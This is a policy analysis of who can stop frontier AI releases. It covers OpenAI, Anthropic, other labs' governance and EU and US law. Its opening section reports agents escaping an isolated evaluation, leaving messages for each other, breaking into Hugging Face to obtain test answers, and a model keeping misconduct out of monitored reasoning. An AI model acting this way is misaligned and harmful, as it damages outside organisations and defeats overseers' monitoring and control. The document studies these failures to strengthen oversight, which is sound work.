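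### Harm before any release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test.

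Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. It knew then that an AI system was responsible but not whose it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models four days later. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive told reporters he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record.

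A gate at public release could not have prevented this. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but for the test OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that customers' version had.

A model can be more dangerous while its developer is testing it for a release decision than after release, because developers reduce safeguards to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model had the tools and instructions that Codex customers get, instead of a simpler research set-up.

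The technical report also shows that OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
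| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken over an internal software service | They took it offline, fixed known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | It did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence of the break-in | It stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it correctly identified the source. They needed a rule that the evaluation must stop until someone could show it was safe to continue; a better alarm would not have helped them much.

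Stopping might not have been enough either. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after the repairs in early July, and within a day the agents had found another way out. The repairs dealt with the flaws staff knew about, but the agents could find new ones. OpenAI should have treated this ability as a reason not to restart in the same environment.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It has extended its automated monitoring to the training and evaluation of frontier models, and it pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, and clearer rules about who can pause work and who approves a restart.

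OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but designing a monitor to catch a known incident is easier than designing one to catch future incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also become less useful if the model can keep signs of misconduct out of that reasoning, as Astra did in tests.

The company also narrowed its research systems' internet access and stopped all training and use of the research prototype on 25 July. It acknowledged that the early controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

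By then, other AI executives were calling on OpenAI to explain more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to assess the models' behaviour. The US Senate was investigating by September, according to *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026). A week after that report, OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating concerning model behaviour and disclosing it publicly (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission*).

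### Too little time, or too few people

A review can also happen at the right point but be too rushed to find much. OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, before its safety team had begun testing the model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. The team then had less than a week for its tests, or nine days according to Fortune (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners. A company representative also said the team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal.

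A week may be enough for a modest update if most of the tests are automated. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's managers might have thought concerns about current models were exaggerated. The party invitations are more worrying than the number of days, because they show that OpenAI had planned the launch before it had any results, so testers who found a serious problem would have had to disrupt those plans.

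A short review also leaves little time for repairs. In 2026, OpenAI took a week to give SecureBio an updated GPT-6.2 after hearing about weak refusals in an earlier version. A team that has seven days and finds a similar problem on the fifth can report it but probably cannot check that a repair works.

The complaints continued after GPT-4o. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. In 2026, SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 for about three weeks before its launch, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the UK institute had finished its tests.

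At Meta, the concern was that fewer people would review new features. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of how new features could affect users' privacy and safety, nearly all of which human reviewers had carried out until then. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. These reviews cover products such as Instagram and WhatsApp and are separate from Meta's policy on catastrophic risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual work.

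Automating simple reviews could improve safety if it gives experts more time for difficult ones, and software may apply a rule more consistently than a tired reviewer. But Meta's assurance depends on how well the system identifies low-risk products. If it handles 900 of 1,000 reviews and wrongly classes 1% of those 900 as low-risk, nine products that needed expert review would launch without it. These errors are hard to notice because a team that doesn't recognise a risk won't mention it in the questionnaire.

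### Tests that mislead

Even a thorough review can be wrong if a model behaves differently in testing than in real use. Some models can recognise when developers are testing them and may then behave better. Mowshowitz raised this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

A test score can also overstate what a model can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted the answers to their cyber test. If they had submitted those answers, their score would have included problems they had not solved. OpenAI calls such cheating a common problem in training and evaluation. But the break-in itself was better evidence of dangerous ability than any score on the test. Reviewers therefore need to examine how a model got its result, especially if the score will determine which safeguards the model gets.

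### Designing a gate that is harder to defeat

To prevent a bypass, a developer can configure its servers to run a model for outside users only after reviewers have authorised that particular use. This should apply to small public tests as well as full launches, because both give users the same model. If a partner company will run its own copy, the developer should hand it over only after approval. Reviewers should also send their decisions directly to the directors, so that the directors don't have to rely on the chief executive's account.

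Testers' doubts are harder to write into a rule. Suppose ten experts try each update, and each has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless one. If their judgements are independent and any one of them can block the launch, they will block 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless updates. A company would soon abandon that rule. It would be more practical to let any expert trigger a short investigation and hold the launch until the result is in. In April 2025, OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out why the model felt off to its testers.

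For internal tests, the developer needs an approval step before it first gives a capable model tools and reduces the model's safeguards. Reviewers should ask whether the test environment would still contain the model if it found a flaw that nobody knew about. Their approval should lapse after any escape, even a minor one, so that fixing the last flaw is not enough to restart the work. Some alerts will be false and will interrupt useful research, but pausing an evaluation does much less harm than a break-in at another company.

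A minimum review period helps only if it begins when testers receive the version the company plans to release. It should also leave time to make at least one repair and repeat the failed test. The company can still plan a launch date, but it should wait for the results before announcing it or sending invitations.

Where software makes most of the decisions, people can recheck a random sample. In the example with nine misclassified products among 900, rechecking 90 would give about a 61% chance of finding at least one, provided the experts recognise the error. Rechecking 300 would raise the chance to about 97%, which is a lot of work but much less than reviewing all 900. Meta could also see whether its system's "low-risk" classifications match its experts' judgment.

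Because tests can mislead, developers should also plan for a wrong approval. They can release a model to a few users first, watch for behaviour that did not appear in the tests, and keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but developers cannot recall released weights, so they need stronger evidence before approving such a release.

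## Who can stop a release inside a company today?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive can refuse to release a model. It is less clear who can stop a release that the chief executive wants. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board has the formal power to do so, and its chair has testified that the committee has delayed models. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, may have that power, depending on how one reads a single sentence in the policy.

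### OpenAI: from the test results to the chief executive

Suppose a new OpenAI model does well enough on cybersecurity tests to concern its testers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence for each safeguard and the residual risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from several parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. It can also ask outside experts to assess the evidence.

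The group has the final say on the threat models and, in doubtful cases, on whether the framework covers a model. The decision about coverage matters because a model outside the framework can launch without this review. But the chief executive or their delegate decides on the release and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.

OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew, so a member who kept recommending against launches would depend on the people they had obstructed for reappointment. Even without that pressure, chief executives tend to choose advisers whose judgement resembles their own.

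A chief executive who released a model against the group's advice would have to expect the staff to find out, which is some deterrent to overruling it. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive parts.

The framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility" into this process. The committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, but directors have to learn of them and act quickly to do so. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September 2026 and started releasing the model on 3 September. Directors who first heard about the decision on 1 September would have had two days to read the evidence, meet and vote.

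### Can the Safety and Security Committee halt a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when the company restructured as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes the ones that affect releases. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee, which now belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release.

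On paper, this gives the committee a veto, and the nonprofit can back it up by removing the company's directors. The best evidence of how the committee behaves is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back.

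Kolter's account is better evidence than OpenAI's written policies because it describes what the committee did, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, when and why. A request that managers accept also doesn't show what would happen if they refused. Still, a committee whose questions regularly delay launches has influence, and managers may prepare more carefully when they expect those questions.

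Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can provide robust oversight. The committee's approval right covers "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets the phrase. The definition matters in cases like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's testers mostly saw a problem of tone and style, so the company could have classed the launch as a product decision that the committee had no right to block.

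The committee may also struggle to find problems on its own. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Without its own staff, the committee depends on what OpenAI's managers and researchers choose to bring to it.

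In September 2026, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but with about a month left, it had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each of them runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

Some overlap is useful, because directors who also sit on the company's board know more about what it plans to release. When they decide on safety, their duty on both boards is to consider only the mission. But they have to consider the company's revenue in other decisions, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they set it aside when deciding on safety.

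The Hugging Face incident also raises the question of what the committee is told. The committee's remit includes development, so it could have asked about the escapes that came before the break-in, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about them. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

OpenAI has not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it still describes the old corporate structure and omits the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI's newer framework for legal compliance does not correct these problems and, according to Not For Private Gain, does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its contractual rights after the company goes public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning to do in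 2027 or sooner.

The committee can probably halt a release if its members know about a problem in time and agree that it is serious, but it is less certain that they would know.

### Anthropic: two executives decide

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report, which covers the company's models as a group. Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the report's risk assessments.

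The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They then send both documents, with their decision, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust therefore ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made.

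A Risk Report comes out every three to six months, and many models come out in between. For those releases, the policy relies on the officer's separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't set out the same sequence of approval and notification for that analysis. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, staff may use it for months before the next Risk Report reviews whether the decision to use it was reasonable.

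Under the policy, "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination", but there is no rule for what happens if they disagree. The most natural reading is that both must agree, so either can block a release. The RSO's listed duties support this reading, because a duty to approve deployments would mean little if the CEO could go ahead without that approval. The RSO also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and could insist on this reading.

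But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses them. If the chief executive does, they could replace an officer who refused to approve a model with someone who would approve it. The officer could take the dispute to the board, which would then in practice decide, but the policy does not guarantee that the dispute would reach the board before the launch.

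Stopping a release is simpler, because Anthropic reserves the right to pause whenever it sees fit and its policy doesn't require the board or the trust to agree.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the trust get a direct say in one situation. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what other systems already pose) plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward. Either body can then block the decision.

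Under the current policy, the board and the trust get their veto only if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision. If the decision relies on the argument only in part, Anthropic only has to publish more about its competitors and its reasoning, and only when it considers the industry-wide risk high. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, however, describes their approval as necessary when a decision is partly based on marginal risk.

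The policy doesn't name anyone to decide what counts as major. The officer interprets the policy, so one of the two executives subject to the veto also judges whether it applies. Suppose a draft report gives four reasons for continuing, including that rivals already sell similar models. The executives could call this a supporting point and approve the report themselves. The board and the trust would still receive the report afterwards, along with the staff's criticisms, and could object that the other three reasons were too weak to justify the decision.

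The trust may never have had occasion to use this veto. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risks from its models to be low, and a company that believes this has little need to justify a release by citing its rivals. The board could also abolish the veto against the trust's wishes. The two executives propose amendments to the policy, and the board consults the trust before approving them but does not need its consent.

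### The trust's power over the board

The trust's main protection against that is its power to choose directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market flotation, describes the trust's power to elect and remove directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. If the trust objected to a release, it could in theory install directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive. That would take time, and the trustees would be unlikely to do it over a single model unless they thought the danger was grave. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he soon returned to the job.

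A majority of authorised seats also does not guarantee a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board in early October, before the flotation. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei's side would have won if the board had split along those lines. The trust could have gained a majority by filling its vacant seat.

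The IPO also gave Anthropic's founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust's strength depends on whether the staff side with it or with the founders.

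Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, together with national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July, the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic (2026) expected him to help mainly with AI's effects on workers and economies. He has made large decisions under uncertainty, but like most trustees of any institution, he would need specialists to tell him whether biological safeguards were good enough.

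The trust can now call on such specialists. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report if the trust requests one. The trust must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly. The trustees can also address the public, as they did in the closing commentary of Anthropic's 2026 report on its public benefits.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

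Four other developers have published shorter accounts of who decides: Google in its Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft in its Frontier Governance Framework, Elon Musk's xAI in its Risk Management Framework, and Meta in its Frontier AI Framework, which its current policy has replaced.

| Developer | Document and date | Who prepares the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Staff, who write a safety case | Internal governance bodies; the February 2025 version gave three company councils as examples |
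| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other disciplines | A leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require safeguards or approve the model |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff, who assess the model and recommend deployment | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | "Risk owners", whom xAI intended to make responsible for particular risks | No named person or body |

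Three of these documents date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their procedures since. None of the four gives anyone outside the company a veto. Microsoft's process is unusual because the staff who recommend a deployment must also argue that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. xAI's risk owners are responsible for reducing risks, but that doesn't by itself let them refuse a release. They could be effective if they had that authority.

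### What employees can do

Employees have no vote on a release at any of these companies, but they often know about problems before the directors do. OpenAI lets any employee report suspected violations of its Preparedness Framework or concerns about how the company applies it, and promises to investigate.

Anthropic's policy is more detailed. Staff can report possible violations anonymously to any of several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports and hears promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation for people who report. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current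 or former employees from raising safety concerns. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

A channel for reporting violations is little use to an employee who thinks the company followed its policy and still made a dangerous decision. Anthropic's yearly outside compliance review has the same limit, since it covers the policy's main procedures but not the quality of the decisions. For example, when Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, one of the lapses it found was that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late.

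For disagreements about substance, the number of people who can read the evidence probably matters more. Anthropic must share each Risk Report without redactions with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full version, but they now get a minimally redacted one. The company had grown and wanted to keep its most sensitive information within a smaller group. That is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can spot mistakes in the most sensitive parts.

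Researchers' objections can delay a release when the leadership is willing to listen. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its own researchers' concerns. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In that case, the head of safety and the test results both supported the researchers. An employee's position is harder when the leadership has heard the objection and wants to launch anyway.

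An employee in that position can resign. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 supports that answer, but staff had let a cyber evaluation continue after an alert in June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Robinson and OpenAI may both be right, since a company can decide carefully about one launch and still have poor habits in its daily research.

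Robinson's departure carried weight because he knew how OpenAI assembled its case for each release. Departures like his can embarrass a company into changing its practices, but they also remove people who might have objected to the next release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has had significant turnover among its safety staff, and the previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face break-in.

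### Outsiders with access but no veto

Anthropic has started bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. When the company filed to go public in October, Mowshowitz thought this was the only part of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development that Anthropic would adopt without waiting for the rest of the industry. A month later, Anthropic also delayed training and releases on its own.

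Embedded evaluators may catch problems that a reader of finished reports would miss. For example, Anthropic's biological filters were not running on its human-feedback platforms. Someone reading a description of the filters would probably have assumed they were on, but an evaluator with access to the systems might have noticed the problem.

The external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports receive a report after the two executives have approved it, and within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, so their criticism can appear up to 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

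The reviewers have some protection from pressure. Their organisations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the individuals must not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

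OpenAI's commitment to outside testing is looser. Its framework provides for independent tests of a model's capabilities if the company decides that a release warrants them and testers are available.

Neither the reviewers nor the embedded evaluators can block a release. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can warn the staff, the executives or the directors, and can go public as far as the confidentiality terms allow. If the executives still want to launch after a warning, the evaluator has to persuade someone else with the power to stop them, which at Anthropic would usually mean the board.

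## Which laws make a gate binding?

Most vetoes inside frontier companies rest on policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite. A law can make a gate harder to ignore in four ways. It can require a risk assessment, require the developer to follow its own safety policy, have a government body test the model before release, or let a government body forbid the release. The first three can still leave the release decision to the developer.

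As of December 2026, the European Union has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. American states mostly hold developers to the policies those developers have published. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, although in June it used export controls to shut off a model. The EU's data protection law and a White House memorandum for federal agencies set rules for organisations that use AI.

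| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Assessment required? | Must follow own policy? | Government test before release? | Can an authority forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | In effect, for developers that signed the Code of Practice | Not routinely | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
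| US federal testing | Voluntary | No | No | If the developer agrees | Not on the basis of the test alone |
| EU data protection law | In force since May 2018 | For high-risk uses of personal data | No | No | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | For high-impact uses | No | The agency tests its own tool | The agency must stop a tool that does not comply |

### The European Union's Code and the Commission's powers

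The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't define the level of risk at which a model is too dangerous to release.

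The Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further. Measure 4.1 requires a developer that signs the Code to set out how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, the developer normally defines tiers of capability, including one that the model has not reached, and must leave a safety margin.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then assess them again.

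On paper this is a complete release gate, and it also covers development and internal use. Its weakness is that the developer both writes and applies the criteria. OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. A company that reaches that conclusion satisfies Measure 4.2 unless the European Commission disputes its reasoning.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers have to find another way to convince the Commission that they comply. Breaking Measure 4.2 is therefore not an offence in itself. But a signatory that released a model after finding its risks unacceptable would struggle to show that it had reduced them as the Act requires.

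The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Suppose a new model turns out to be good at attacking power grids. The Commission can demand the developer's documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer fixes that the Commission makes binding. It can also request specific safeguards or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

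These powers mostly apply after release. No developer needs the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a signatory's report on its model is due at about the time of the launch, so officials may still be reading it after the public has access. If the developer releases the weights, a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the second month on its own judgement, and OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided on their delays in 2026. It is therefore hard to predict how quickly the Commission would act against a popular model, or how much evidence it would want first.

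### California and New York: promises that a developer must keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500m. They must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

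SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and does not require state approval for a release. A developer breaks the law if it releases a certain kind of model without strong safeguards when its own framework rules that out. But if the framework only promises to "consider" the risk, the developer can legally release the model after doing so.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Public criticism might deter this, but the law does not forbid it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its rivals did.

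Companies can also put their legally binding promises and their more ambitious ones in separate documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties, so SB 53 may not require OpenAI to keep a promise that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework. California could still act if a company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

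The maximum penalty under California's law is $1m per violation. The smallest company subject to the framework duty earns that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a valuable model. A company found to have broken its own safety policy could be hurt more by lost customers or private lawsuits. California is still working out how to implement the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

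New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

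The original wording would have let a court or the state's attorney general challenge the developer's judgement. Under the amended law, the state can check whether the developer followed its policy and described it honestly, but it has no general standard for deciding whether the policy was too weak.

Illinois has passed a law similar to those in the other two states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but it does not explain why New York had to remove its general ban on unreasonable risk, which would not have set any scores.

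### Federal testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release if developers submit them. An executive order of June 2026 kept this testing voluntary. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check which models the framework covered or what the testers looked for.

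Even without a testing law, the government has stopped one model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

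The directive was a veto in practice but a poor gate, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand and no published test to pass afterwards. Sexton also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no comparable order. The government may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but without a public explanation, customers could not tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

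The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added commitments but no legal powers. It came out of a meeting between President Trump and technology executives on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four points centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

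Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors, and deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Amodei says the Accord advocates something like Anthropic's embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

Even if auditors can't veto a release, audits could improve releases by catching lapses such as the inactive biological filters at Anthropic. But a court has no reason to stop a company that ignores its auditor if the company's commitment is only morally binding. Whether an audit can block a release will depend on the powers each company gives its auditor or board.

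### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make CAISI's testing compulsory. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, examine their safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block them. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

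*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". Disclosure and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company in ordinary cases, but they are much weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

The deadline creates a further problem when several companies submit models at the same time. Suppose CAISI has one team that needs 30 days per model, the law allows 45 days, and three companies submit models on the same day. The team would finish the first model on day 30, the second on day 60 and the third on day 90, but the second and third companies could release theirs on day 45 without a result. Even with a second team, one of the three models would be unfinished at the deadline.

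Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. In the example, 30 extra days would give a single team time to finish the second model but not the third. More staff would also help. CAISI's budget is $15m a year, and Sexton wants at least $100m. Khan expects that even then the main constraints would be a shortage of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and of secure facilities for classified work. Running the tests takes relatively little computing power.

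OpenAI is right to worry about deadlines, because an agency with no time limit could stop a release by doing nothing. But its proposal puts the whole burden of the agency's delay on the public. Allowing an extension that a senior official had to justify in writing would share that burden more evenly.

The proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override these laws before CAISI has working methods for measuring dangers such as loss of control. Developers would then temporarily have fewer binding duties than they do now under SB 53.

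### The bills in Congress

None of the main federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

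Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The government would license private auditors, and developers would pay them. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. However, Sexton notes that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. An auditor who was worried but unsure that disaster was imminent might have no duty to notify the Secretary.

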